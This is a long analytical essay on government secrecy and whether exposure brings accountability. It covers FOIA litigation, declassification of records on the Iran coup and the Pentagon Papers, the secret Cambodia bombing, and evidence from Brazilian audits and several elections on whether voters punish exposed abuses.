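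The handling of records on the September 2001 attacks shows how much declassification depends on political will. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complained that a 7,000-word summary of pre-attack intelligence on al-Qaeda was still classified, against the stated wishes of the commission that had investigated the attacks. The board, which only advises the president, had pressed for the records for nearly two decades before the government released them on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to its *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, by then attorney general, promised further releases. Victims' families had already obtained some evidence by suing Saudi Arabia, including a video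 of the US Capitol filmed by a man who had helped two of the hijackers find housing.

### Asking for a record

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, a federal agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request for its records. It may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the CIA uses it to withhold information about "intelligence sources and methods".

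The agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any such record, so a requester who wants to know whether a program exists learns nothing. Lawyers call this refusal a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would not say whether it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted such responses if the agency publicly justifies its refusal as fully as it can.

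The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives the latest figures for the whole government:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Overdue requests at year's end | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Average days for a simple request | 44 | 49 |
| Full-time staff | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Overdue appeals at year's end | 5,382 | 11,652 |

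Agencies spent $661.4 million on FOIA in 2025 and fully granted 9.5% of the requests they processed. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that they fully granted 12% in 2024 and 16% in 2023.

These averages are a poor guide to secret programs, because the Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests and Exemption 1 accounted for only 0.21% of the exemptions that agencies cited. Requests for military records take longer. The Defense Department averaged 200 days for complex requests in fiscal year 2024, according to FOIA Advisor's *FOIA News*, and its backlog then grew by 42% in a year, as NOTUS reports. The low figure for Exemption 1 is not reassuring, since nobody requests records about secrets they don't know exist.

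The backlog has grown partly because staff numbers fell and partly because requests rose. Some agencies have tried to reduce the work. In August 2025 the Energy Department told everyone with a request from before October 2024 to confirm within 30 days that they were still interested or risk having it closed, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). The Pentagon has asked for a new power to withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) warns that this could keep a wide range of defence records from the public.

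### Suing for a record

A requester whose appeal fails can sue. In 1974 Congress overrode Gerald Ford's veto to let judges decide for themselves whether a record is properly classified, and to let them read it in private. Usually, though, the agency files a sworn statement from an official who explains what harm releasing the record would do. Judges give this statement substantial weight and ask mainly whether it is plausible. The requester has not seen the record and so can rarely show that the official is wrong, which helps explain why the government nearly always wins.

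The Supreme Court strengthened this deference in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). John Sims and Sidney Wolfe had asked for the names of researchers and institutions that took part in MKULTRA, a CIA research program on controlling human behaviour that drugged some people without their knowledge. The Court held that a 1947 law let the agency's director withhold the identity of anyone who supplied information the agency needed, even if it had never promised them secrecy. It added that a foreign spy service might piece together an important secret from details that look harmless, and that the director was better placed than a judge to assess this risk.

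The argument about harmless details is sometimes right, but it can justify withholding almost anything. Steven Aftergood, a campaigner against needless secrecy, sued for intelligence budget figures and lost in 2005. As Sagar recounts, the judge ruled that Aftergood's view of the risk was "of no moment" because the law left the decision to the director. A former director, William Colby, had told Congress that publishing even a single total would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. Congress required the government to publish the total from 2007. The government has done so every year since, and most details are still secret.

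### Secrets about illegal conduct

Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law. The words "in order to" weaken the ban, since an agency can usually offer another reason for secrecy. Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, shows that courts have gone further and treated illegality as irrelevant. In 2012 a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold records of waterboarding as an "intelligence method", whether or not the method was lawful. In the same year a judge let the government hide its interpretation of section 215 of the Patriot Act, and held that it made no difference whether officials had misled Congress about the surveillance the section allowed. The public learned that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans only when Snowden leaked it a year later, although the requesters had known roughly what to ask for and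 had sued for it.

Condon proposes that established illegality should be a ground for disclosure that only the most pressing security need could outweigh. If illegality is alleged but not established, the case for disclosure would be stronger the more plausible the allegation.

The legal scholar Mary Cheh argued in 1984 that courts have no workable way of judging particular secrets and should review only the system that produces them. But she made an exception where there are reasonable grounds to believe that officials are using secrecy to cover up violations of federal law. Disclosure also raises practical problems. The record of an illegal interrogation may name an informant, whom publication would endanger just as much as if the interrogation had been lawful, though a judge can release a policy and its legal reasoning while the agency blacks out names. A judge might also have to rule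 on an entire program to decide whether to release one memo. These objections defeat a rule of automatic disclosure, which Condon does not propose. The weakness of her rule is that a requester needs some evidence of illegality to begin with, and if the secret is deep, that evidence will probably have to come from a leak.

### Britain's 20-year rule

British departments must give the National Archives the records they select for preservation by the time the records are 20 years old. The limit was 30 years until Parliament shortened it in 2010, and the change took about a decade to phase in. Unlike Americans, people who request records in Britain can also turn to an Information Commissioner outside the ministries, who can order a department to release a record, although ministers can veto the order.

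These rules hardly apply to the intelligence services. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and ministers can approve keeping security records beyond 20 years. Departments have also ignored the rules. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans who had suffered abuse under colonial rule, the Foreign Office admitted that it held thousands of files from former colonies that it should have reviewed decades earlier. Colonial officials had destroyed many others before independence. So although Britain opens ordinary cabinet papers sooner than the United States, it is probably worse at opening the records of secret programs.

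### The 1953 coup in Iran

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. An American magazine described the CIA's part in 1954, and Kermit Roosevelt, who had run the operation in Tehran, published a memoir about it in 1979. But the State Department's official documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, left out the CIA's part entirely in its 1989 volume on Iran in the period of the coup. Historians protested, and the chairman of the department's advisory committee resigned. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable" and to appear within 30 years of the events.

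The CIA promised to open its files on the 1953 coup in Iran, but admitted in 1997 that it had destroyed most of them in the early 1960s. In March 2000 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, acknowledged that the United States had played a significant role in the coup. A month later the *New York Times* published a leaked CIA history of the operation. In 2013, after a FOIA request by the National Security Archive, a private research group, the agency released a passage from another internal history stating that the CIA had directed the coup. The State Department published a new volume of records on the coup in June 2017, after delaying it for several years, partly because of nuclear negotiations with Iran.

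The full official account came 64 years after the coup. By then Dwight Eisenhower, who had approved the operation, was dead, and so were Kermit Roosevelt and the men who had led the CIA and the State Department at the time. Voters and prosecutors could no longer hold any of them to account. A magazine, a memoir and a leak had already exposed the operation, but the records released under the rules were more reliable. Readers no longer had to trust an old spy's memory or an anonymous source, and historians could follow the decisions from one cable to the next. One cable shows CIA headquarters telling its station in Tehran to give up after a first attempt had failed, a day before the coup succeeded.

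Even this record has gaps that no later rule can fill, because officials can release only what somebody wrote down and kept. The CIA destroyed most of its MKULTRA files in 1973, and later destroyed its videotapes of interrogations. Delays also persist despite the 30-year limit. In its report on the series for 2025, the State Department complained to Congress that declassification reviews often take a decade or more. Agencies had begun reviewing records for some long-stalled volumes on covert action, but only after the National Security Council told them to.

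## From exposure to policy change: the Pentagon Papers

A leak can reach the public while the government is still carrying out a policy, so it should have a better chance of changing that policy than records released under a 25-year rule, which rarely come out in time. The most famous test is the Pentagon Papers, the secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg gave to the press in 1971. The leak's effect is unusually easy to check because pollsters measured opposition to the war, and the department counted soldiers in Vietnam, for years before the leak and also after it.

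### How the study became public

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, ordered the study in 1967. According to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), he thought by then that the United States should withdraw and negotiate, and he hoped a full record would help later governments avoid similar mistakes. Leslie Gelb, who led the work, gave the study to McNamara's successor on 15 January 1969, according to *Pentagon Papers Released 6/13/11* (2011). It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, and the department made about fifteen copies. Richard Nixon, who became president on 20 January, did not know the study existed.

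The Pentagon Papers showed that Lyndon Johnson's administration had repeatedly misled the public. The United States had been secretly raiding North Vietnam for months before August 1964, when, after reported attacks on American ships, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which let Johnson use force. Officials had drafted the resolution before those attacks. By September they had decided they would have to bomb North Vietnam, although Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 he decided to send ground troops on the offensive, and concealed that decision too.

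Ellsberg had helped plan the war at the Pentagon and written much of the study's section on John F. Kennedy. In 1969, while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the military, he read the whole study and began to photocopy it. Before going to the press, he urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read it, and he gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, including Senator George McGovern. None of the members would release it, although the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say on the floor. In March 1971 Ellsberg gave his copies to Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*, which worked on them for three months. The FBI had investigated Ellsberg in 1970 over an allegation that he had copied the study, so the leak came close to failing.

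The *Times* published its first article on 13 June 1971. Two days later a judge stopped the series at the government's request, but Ellsberg, by then in hiding, sent copies to other newspapers. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that the government had not justified the ban, which had held up the *Times* for 15 days.

| Event | Date | Distance from publication |
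|---|---|---|
| Secret raids on North Vietnam under way | early 1964 | about 7 years before |
| Gelb delivers the study | 15 January 1969 | 29 months before |
| First article | 13 June 1971 | |
| Nixon wins re-election | 7 November 1972 | 17 months after |
| Paris accords end the American war in Vietnam | 27 January 1973 | 19 months after |
| American bombing of Cambodia ends | 15 August 1973 | 26 months after |
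| Government releases the whole study | 13 June 2011 | 40 years after |

The exposure lag was therefore about seven years for the raids and just over six for Johnson's decision on ground troops. Johnson had already retired when people who had voted for him in 1964 because he seemed the more cautious candidate learned what his officials had been planning. The response lag is harder to state because the Papers exposed an earlier government's decisions. It is 19 months if counted to the Paris accords and 26 if counted to the end of the bombing in Cambodia, but neither figure shows that the leak caused the change.

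The official release took much longer. The National Archives (2011) reported that about a third of the pages it opened that year had been missing from the most widely used published edition. Ellsberg had kept back the volumes on peace negotiations, which the State Department declassified in 2002. The National Security Archive (2011) compared the government's claims of harm with the documents and concluded that the case for secrecy had been very weak even in 1971.

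### Opinion and troop levels

Most of the shift in American opinion against the Vietnam War came before the Pentagon Papers leaked. Gallup had been asking since 1965 whether the United States had made a mistake in sending troops to Vietnam, and a majority first said yes in August 1968, almost three years before the leak. This timing counts against the simplest account of the leak's influence, which is that it turned Americans against the war. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times worried that publishing the Pentagon Papers would destroy*, for example, credits Ellsberg with accelerating a shift in public opinion. The table shows figures from Gallup (2016) alongside the official troop counts that Evans (1973) compiled for Congress in *U.S. Military Personnel Strengths by Country of Location Since World War II*.

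| Month | Called the war a mistake | US troops in Vietnam at month's end |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | 53% | 537,600 |
| September 1969 | 58% | 510,500 |
| May 1970 | 56% | 427,800 |
| May 1971 | 61% | 250,200 |
| January 1973 | 60% | 21,500 |

Opposition to the Vietnam War was at 61% a month before the leak and 60% a year and a half after it. Gallup's *55 percent favor pulling out of Vietnam by End of 1971* (1970) also reported majority support for a withdrawal deadline nine months before the *Times* began publishing the papers.

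Troop withdrawals did not speed up much after the leak either. The number of American troops in Vietnam fell by an average of 11,700 a month from its peak of 543,400 in April 1969 to the end of May 1971, and by 11,900 a month from then until the end of 1972. In *Speech by Richard Nixon (7 April 1971)*, given two months before the leak, the president had promised to bring home another 100,000 troops between May and December and had named total withdrawal as his goal. Troop numbers fell by 91,500 over those months, so he did not go beyond what he had already announced. The leak also did not keep him from resuming heavy bombing of North Vietnam in 1972.

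These figures cannot rule out every direct effect. Gallup's series has no reading between May 1971 and January 1973, so it would have missed a temporary rise in opposition. American casualties were also falling, which may have reduced opposition to the war while the Papers increased it. But if the leak shortened the war by persuading the public, that effect does not show up in the polls or in the pace of withdrawal.

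Many people were not following the story. In late June 1971, with the case before the Supreme Court, Gallup found that 57% of adults had heard of the articles. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had been right to publish, or about a third of all adults (Gallup, 2021). Those who did follow the story were reading about Johnson and his predecessors. Kissinger told Nixon on the first day that the leak "doesn't hurt us domestically" because it indicted the previous administration, though he thought it would weaken the current administration's position with North Vietnam. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, was more worried because he thought ordinary people would ignore the details and conclude that they could not trust any president.

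Haldeman may have been right about trust, but voters, whatever their reasons, did not use the next election to punish secrecy about Vietnam. In November 1972, Nixon won 61% of the vote and 520 electoral votes against McGovern, who had campaigned to end the war.

### The plumbers and Watergate

A more persuasive account centers on Nixon's reaction to the leak. Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers*, which draws on his White House tapes, says he was indifferent at first because the study ended before he took office, but then convinced himself that Gelb and two other former officials, Morton Halperin and Paul Warnke, had leaked it and would leak his own secrets next. He had at least two secrets to protect. During the 1968 campaign he had urged South Vietnam to stay away from peace talks that might have helped his opponent, and in 1969 he had bombed Cambodia. On the second day of the *Times* series,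 he asked Haldeman how much Halperin knew about the bombing.

Nixon was wrong about the culprits, and kept to his theory even after his staff identified Ellsberg. He set up a White House unit, nicknamed the plumbers because it dealt with leaks, and its members broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for his records. Two of the burglary's organizers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, later planned the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in June 1972. Nixon tried to hide the White House's part in it, and the cover-up forced him to resign in August 1974.

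Watergate also weakened Nixon in dealing with Congress over the war. American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia after the Paris accords, and in the summer of 1973 Congress was ready to cut off funding for the bombing. On 30 June Nixon agreed to stop by 15 August unless Congress approved more (*The Shadow War in Cambodia*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017). That November Congress overrode his veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president may keep forces in combat without its consent.

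Kobrick, a historian with the federal courts, accepts most of this sequence. He thinks the leak and Nixon's "overzealous response" together began the chain of events that ended in Watergate. The personal link through Hunt and Liddy is solid, but it is less certain that Nixon's aides would have stayed within the law if Ellsberg had kept quiet. The White House had asked the FBI to tap its own officials' phones in 1969, and in 1970 an aide had drawn up a plan for more break-ins and wiretaps.

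Watergate was also only one reason Congress could impose its will in 1973. Congress had already barred American ground troops from Cambodia and Laos in December 1970, before the leak and the burglary. By the end of March 1973 only 225 American military personnel remained in Vietnam, so a member who voted to cut off funds no longer risked seeming to abandon an army in the field. The indirect account cannot explain the Paris accords, because Nixon's government signed them soon after his landslide, when he was at the height of his power.

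If the indirect account is right, the leak worked because Nixon panicked. A calmer president could have let the Democrats take the blame, as Nixon first thought of doing. A defender of leaks might answer that the outcome was less accidental than it looks, because leaders with secrets of their own are likely to overreact, but one president's behaviour is poor evidence of how often that happens. Looking back after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Ellsberg stressed how well presidents keep secrets, and said in an interview that Portside republished that the Papers had foreshadowed both wars in this respect.

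### The secret bombing of Cambodia

The secret that worried Nixon in June 1971, the bombing of Cambodia, had been in the newspapers for two years. On 18 March 1969, 48 American B-52 bombers attacked North Vietnamese bases in officially neutral Cambodia. By May 1970 they had flown 3,875 missions there. The North Vietnamese obviously knew who was bombing them, but Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the news from Congress and the press. They briefed only a handful of congressional leaders, and even the secretary of the Air Force did not know.

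The bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam, and radar controllers on the ground then directed them across the border. Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at one base, burned every paper that showed where the bombs had fallen. The reports in the ordinary files listed the targets in South Vietnam instead.

The bombing of Cambodia stayed secret for 52 days. On 9 May 1969 the *New York Times* reported it on the front page in *Raids in Cambodia By U.S. Unprotested* (Beecher, 1969), which cited administration sources. The story was accurate, and within hours Kissinger had asked the FBI to find those sources, according to *Reporter breaks news of secret bombing in Cambodia*. The FBI tapped the phones of 17 officials but caught nobody. The public took little notice, and the secret missions continued for another year. When Nixon announced a ground invasion of Cambodia in the spring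 of 1970, he said on television that the United States had not moved against the bases there in the previous five years. As late as March 1973 the Pentagon sent the Senate a report on air operations in Cambodia that omitted every B-52 raid before May 1970.

William Beecher's front-page story in a leading newspaper was true but had no effect on the bombing, probably because nobody with first-hand knowledge would confirm it. Beecher had unnamed sources and no documents to print, and a senator who asked for the files would have received false ones. North Vietnam could not protest without admitting that it had troops in Cambodia, and Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, had told an American envoy that he would ignore attacks in unpopulated areas.

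By 1973 Congress had a witness in Knight, who had left the Air Force after objecting to the false reports and had written to a senator in December 1972. His letter reached Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes waited until July 1973, when the general who had commanded the air force in Vietnam in 1969 came before the committee for promotion, and asked him about Cambodia. The general confirmed the raids in closed session. On 16 July the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, acknowledged them publicly, four years and two months after Beecher's story.

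Congress forced Nixon to accept an August deadline for ending the bombing of Cambodia 16 days before Schlesinger admitted to the secret raids. Hughes and a few others already knew of Knight's letter, but Congress as a whole acted without official confirmation. The dates therefore do not support an encyclopedia entry, *Cambodia, Bombing of*, which credits Congress with stopping the bombing after determining that Nixon had conducted it improperly. If exposure came in May 1969, it was very fast but the response took more than four years, while exposure in July 1973 would have been too late to cause the response.

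The admission did help establish who was responsible. Melvin Laird, secretary of defense at the time, said he had never authorized anyone to falsify records. Time reported that the Senate committee then released a November 1969 memorandum, with his initials on it, that proposed bombing other targets to give officials a credible cover story. A year later the House Judiciary Committee considered including the falsified records in its case for impeaching Nixon, but decided against it.

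Beecher's story helped end the prosecution of Ellsberg, though it had no consequence for Cambodia. Because of the story, the FBI tapped Halperin's home phone, among others, and recorded Ellsberg on it. In May 1973 the judge trying Ellsberg for espionage and theft, who already knew about the burglary at the psychiatrist's office, learned of these illegal recordings and dismissed all the charges.

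## Whether voters punish exposed security abuses

Nixon's landslide in 1972 is weak evidence of how voters treat officials responsible for an exposed abuse, because the Pentagon Papers mostly embarrassed his predecessors. Retrospective voting means judging a government by its record instead of its promises. It can restrain officials in two ways. Voters may replace a bad official with a better one, and an official who expects this may behave well to keep the job.

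To punish abuses in a secret program, voters have to learn of the program before they vote and connect it with somebody on the ballot. They also have to care about it enough for it to outweigh the economy and everything else at stake, and they need another candidate who would act differently.

Voters often learn of abuses too late to punish them at the polls. The *New York Times* had drafted its story on George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping before the November 2004 election, but held it at the administration's request and published it in December 2005. Snowden exposed PRISM, which had begun under Bush, seven months after Barack Obama won his last election. Politicians can also act to avoid punishment. *Information and electoral accountability* (2019), a brief from the International Growth Centre, a research network, cites studies of politicians who timed their wrongdoing around elections,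 kept damaging information from voters or bought more votes to offset the damage.

Voters have difficulty connecting a secret program with a candidate because planners often design covert operations so that leaders can plausibly deny approving them. Governments may also confidentially brief a few opposition leaders, who then find it awkward to attack what they privately accepted. If the main parties agree on security policy, a voter who objects to an abuse has no major party to vote for.

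Voters are least likely to care when the victims are foreigners. Foreigners cannot vote, few of them have relatives who can, and no legislator represents them. Even a voter who is appalled by the abuse may still choose a candidate based on taxes or hospitals.

### Experiments with corrupt politicians

Researchers cannot expose security abuses at random and measure how people vote, so the best evidence comes from local corruption. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each to examine how federal money had been spent. It put summaries of their findings online and gave them to the media. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) covers 373 mayors who were eligible for re-election in October 2004. The auditors reached some of their towns before the vote and others only afterwards. Because the lottery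 determined which towns were audited first, any difference in how equally corrupt mayors fared in the two groups should reflect what voters had learned.

On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. But the effect depended on what the auditors had found. About 53% of mayors with clean published reports were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three reported violations. Among mayors audited after the vote, roughly 40% won, whatever the auditors later found. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, publicity lowered the chance of re-election by seven points for mayors with two violations and by almost 14 for mayors with three. Local radio increased both the penalty for violations and the reward for a clean report. In towns with one station, two violations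 lowered a mayor's chance by 11 points, while in towns with local radio a clean report raised it by 17.

The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The preferred estimate leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations and is still significant only at the 10% level. With those towns included, the effect of each extra violation is about half as large and could be zero.

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, sought a more general answer through a set of coordinated randomized trials called Metaketa I. They fixed their main analysis in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found. Research teams completed six of the seven planned trials, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with a total of 24,007 observations. In the two months before an election, they gave individual voters flyers, text messages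 or videos about how their politicians had performed. Bad news had no clear effect on support for the incumbent, which rose by 0.36 percentage points among people for whom the information was bad news (95% confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51). Good news had no clear effect either.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Ferraz and Finan's main figures are for whether mayors won or lost, which a few votes can decide in a close race. Each extra violation cut a mayor's margin of victory by 3.4 points, a change that requires fewer than two voters in a hundred to switch sides. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect only changes of about five voters in a hundred or more, so they could have missed an effect that small.

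Publicity probably explains more of the difference between the Brazilian and Metaketa results. Brazilians heard the audit findings on the radio and from rival candidates, one of whom showed them on a large screen in the middle of town. Voters there knew their neighbours had heard the findings too. Most people in the Metaketa trials received the information privately, and on average it did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort.

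*Mass Political Information on Social Media*, by Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, describes a 2018 experiment in Mexico that tested whether voters respond more to information about government spending when it reaches more people. The researchers worked with a campaign group that ran Facebook advertisements about irregular municipal spending. They randomly assigned 128 municipalities to receive no advertisements, or advertisements aimed at 20% or 80% of the electorate. In targeted areas, clean incumbents gained two to three points if the campaign covered 20% of the municipality and seven to eight if it covered 80%. This suggests that people respond more when they can discuss the news with others who have seen it. But the parties with the worst records did not lose a statistically significant share of the vote. Voters may already have known about those records, or may already have decided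 to abandon these parties for a new one that won nationwide by a wide margin that year.

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020), which combines the available studies, found that corrupt candidates lost nothing on average in field experiments but about 32 points in survey experiments, where people say how they would vote in a hypothetical race. Incerti thinks that weak treatments may make the field results too small, and that people's desire to give a respectable answer makes the survey results too large. The IGC brief also finds that private information has consistently weak effects, and that official findings spread by the media may have stronger ones.

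Exposed security abuses usually get plenty of media coverage, so voters tend to hear about them. In other respects, conditions in Brazil were unusually favourable for voters to punish abuses. Official auditors had established the facts, on a date the mayor did not choose. The voters were also the victims, as in the town of Capelinha, where officials used fake receipts to account for medical supplies that may never have existed.

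Regular exposure of this kind also seems to deter corruption. Ferraz and Finan (2011) found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* that Brazilian mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan report that a past audit cut later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely, so mayors had reason to fear legal action as well as voters. An official with a secret program has less reason to worry. Suppose the program has a one-in-five chance of coming out before the next election, and that exposure would hurt the official's chance of re-election as much as three violations hurt a Brazilian mayor's. The secret program would then lower the official's expected chance of re-election by less than three percentage points.

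### Five elections after an exposure

The table lists five elections that followed the exposure of a security abuse, intelligence failure or deception. Each date is when the main facts became public, though in every case people knew or suspected part of the story earlier.

| What came out | Main facts public | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France sank the *Rainbow Warrior* | 22 September 1985 | France, 16 March 1986 | Governing Socialists lost their majority |
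| Iran-Contra affair | 25 November 1986 | United States, 8 November 1988 | Reagan's vice president won, 53% to 46% |
| Madrid bombers were probably Islamists, not Basque separatists | 13 March 2004 | Spain, 14 March 2004 | Governing Popular Party lost office |
| Abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib | 28 April 2004 | United States, 2 November 2004 | Bush won, 51% to 48% |
| Failure of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons | 14 July 2004 | Britain, 5 May 2005 | Labour won with a much smaller majority |

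### Abu Ghraib and American opinion on torture

American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, in late 2003, and CBS broadcast photographs of the abuse in April 2004. Voters have seen few security abuses so clearly. In a Pew survey soon afterwards, 76% of Americans said they had seen the pictures, according to Business Journal's *Iraq Prison Scandal Hits Home, But Most Reject Troop Pullout*. In the same survey, 44% approved of President Bush's performance and 48% disapproved. The Independent reported that a majority called the invasion of Iraq a mistake for the first time, which pollsters attributed mainly to the scandal. In another report that summer, the newspaper had Bush trailing his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, by 45% to 53%.

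The pollsters may have overstated the effect of the photographs. Pew Research Center figures show that the share of Americans who thought the Iraq war had helped the fight against terrorism fell from 59% in December 2003 to 50% in mid-March 2004, before the public had seen the photographs, and then to 43% in June. April 2004 was also the deadliest month of the war up to then for American troops.

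Some voters were beginning to blame people above the guards. In one Annenberg poll, 31% thought the soldiers had followed orders and 47% thought they had acted on their own. Two weeks later the figures were 48% and 30%, according to the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of Bush. But the orders could have come from a colonel or from the president, and the administration blamed a few rogue soldiers. Voters also knew only part of the story, since the *Washington Post* did not reveal the CIA's network of secret prisons until 2 November 2005, a year after the election.

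Bush's victory closely resembled his first. Newport and Moore found in *Key Insights From Election* that only three states had switched parties since 2000. *Fear in the Voting Booth*, an academic study of the election, treats it as puzzling both that Bush won at all and that he won so narrowly after his approval had reached about 90% following the September 2001 attacks. Abu Ghraib may therefore have lost him some votes, but fear of terrorism probably kept other voters with him. Kerry was also a weak choice for voters who wanted to punish Bush over Iraq, because he had voted to authorize the war. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that he never explained how his own strategy would be much better.

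Many Americans thought torture could be justified. In July 2004, soon after the Abu Ghraib photographs were published, 43% told Pew that torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information could often or sometimes be justified. The figure was 54% in 2009. After the Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings on CIA interrogations in December 2014, 51% called the agency's methods justified and 29% called them unjustified.

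Public opinion of other secret operations seems to have depended partly on whom they affected. In February 2013, 56% of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists abroad and 26% disapproved. Four months later, Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' own phone records. At first 56% called this acceptable, but by January 2014, when asked a somewhat different question, 53% disapproved of the government's program. If Incerti is right about how much people exaggerate in surveys, even that much disapproval is a poor guide to how they vote.

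### Britain, Iran-Contra and the *Rainbow Warrior*

Tony Blair's government justified the invasion of Iraq with secret intelligence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. In July 2004, an official review found that much of this intelligence was unreliable. A week before the 2005 election, the attorney general's doubts about the war's legality leaked. Labour's share of the vote fell from 41% to 35%, and its majority in the House of Commons fell from 167 seats to 66.

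This looks like real but incomplete punishment. The Conservatives, the only party that could have replaced Labour, had also supported the war, and their share of the vote rose by less than a point. The Liberal Democrats had opposed it and gained nearly four points. In the London seat of Bethnal Green and Bow, which has a large Muslim population, an antiwar candidate narrowly defeated a Labour member who had voted for the invasion. Labour also lost votes over university fees, and after eight years in office it would probably have lost some anyway, though its economic record helped it.

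The Iran-Contra affair began to emerge on 3 November 1986, the day before Americans elected a new Congress, when a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. The attorney general did not announce that some of the money had gone to Nicaraguan rebels until three weeks later. Reagan's approval in Gallup's polls fell from 63% in late October to 47% in early December. But the next election was two years away and he could not stand again, so voters had no chance to remove him.

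Voters could have blamed his vice president, George H. W. Bush, in 1988, but Bush said he had been out of the loop. Michael Dukakis, his Democratic opponent, attacked him over the arms sales and lost badly. Unemployment was close to its lowest in 14 years, and Reagan had become popular again. A court filing on 30 October 1992, four days before Bush lost to Bill Clinton, revealed notes suggesting that he had known more than he admitted. By then he had been president for nearly four years and was already behind because of a weak economy.

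In France the governing party did lose. On 10 July 1985 French foreign intelligence agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, drowning a photographer, Fernando Pereira. Greenpeace had been about to use the ship to protest against nuclear tests in the Pacific. The New Zealand police soon arrested two of the agents, and on 22 September the prime minister, Laurent Fabius, admitted that they had acted under orders. Exposure took ten weeks, which is very short for a covert operation, mainly because another state was investigating.

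The Socialists lost the next election six months later, but they were already heading for defeat before the ship sank. Unemployment was high, they had abandoned much of their economic program in 1983, and they had won only 21% of the vote in the 1984 European elections. In March 1986 they won about 31%. Charles Hernu, who had resigned as defence minister over the affair, won a seat in parliament. The parties of the right had largely attacked the cover-up rather than the operation, and they also supported the nuclear tests.

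When French voters re-elected President François Mitterrand in 1988, they also did not know that the head of the intelligence service had written in 1986 that Mitterrand personally approved the operation. The public learned of this only in 2005, when *Le Monde* published the account, nine years after Mitterrand's death.

### Spain in March 2004

Spain's 2004 general election comes closest to one decided by an exposure. Bombs on commuter trains killed 192 people in Madrid on 11 March, three days before the vote. The Popular Party government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group. The Elcano Royal Institute's *War, Terrorism and Elections* explains why the bombers' identity mattered so much politically. An ETA attack would have helped the government, which had a strong record against the group, while an attack by Islamists would have reminded voters that it had supported the unpopular war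 in Iraq.

On the first day police found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses, but ministers kept naming ETA as the main suspect almost until the vote. Journalists doubted the ministers from the start. On the evening before the election the interior minister announced the arrest of five suspects, none of them Basque.

Polls taken before the attacks found that between 59% and 70% of Spaniards expected the Popular Party to win. The Socialists beat it by 11.0 million votes to 9.8 million. The Elcano Royal Institute used surveys, turnout and postal votes to estimate that the attacks brought out 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote, kept 300,000 others at home and changed the choice of 1.1 million. These numbers are large enough to have decided the result, but they cover every effect of the attacks, including grief, fear and anger about Iraq.

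Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, compared people who voted after the bombings with people who had voted before them, and concluded that the attacks cost the government support. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards what changed their minds, but it cannot separate the effect of the bombs from the effect of the government's account of them, since early voters knew about neither.

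The Elcano Royal Institute considered four explanations for the Socialists' victory. It concluded that the party could not have won without an existing desire for change, Spain's part in the Iraq war and the attacks themselves. It judged that the fourth, manipulation of information by and against the government, only reinforced the other three. Anger at the government's account could have decided the popular vote by itself only if it moved about 630,000 people from the Popular Party to the Socialists, or brought out twice that many new Socialist voters. It may have done so, but no estimate isolates its effect.

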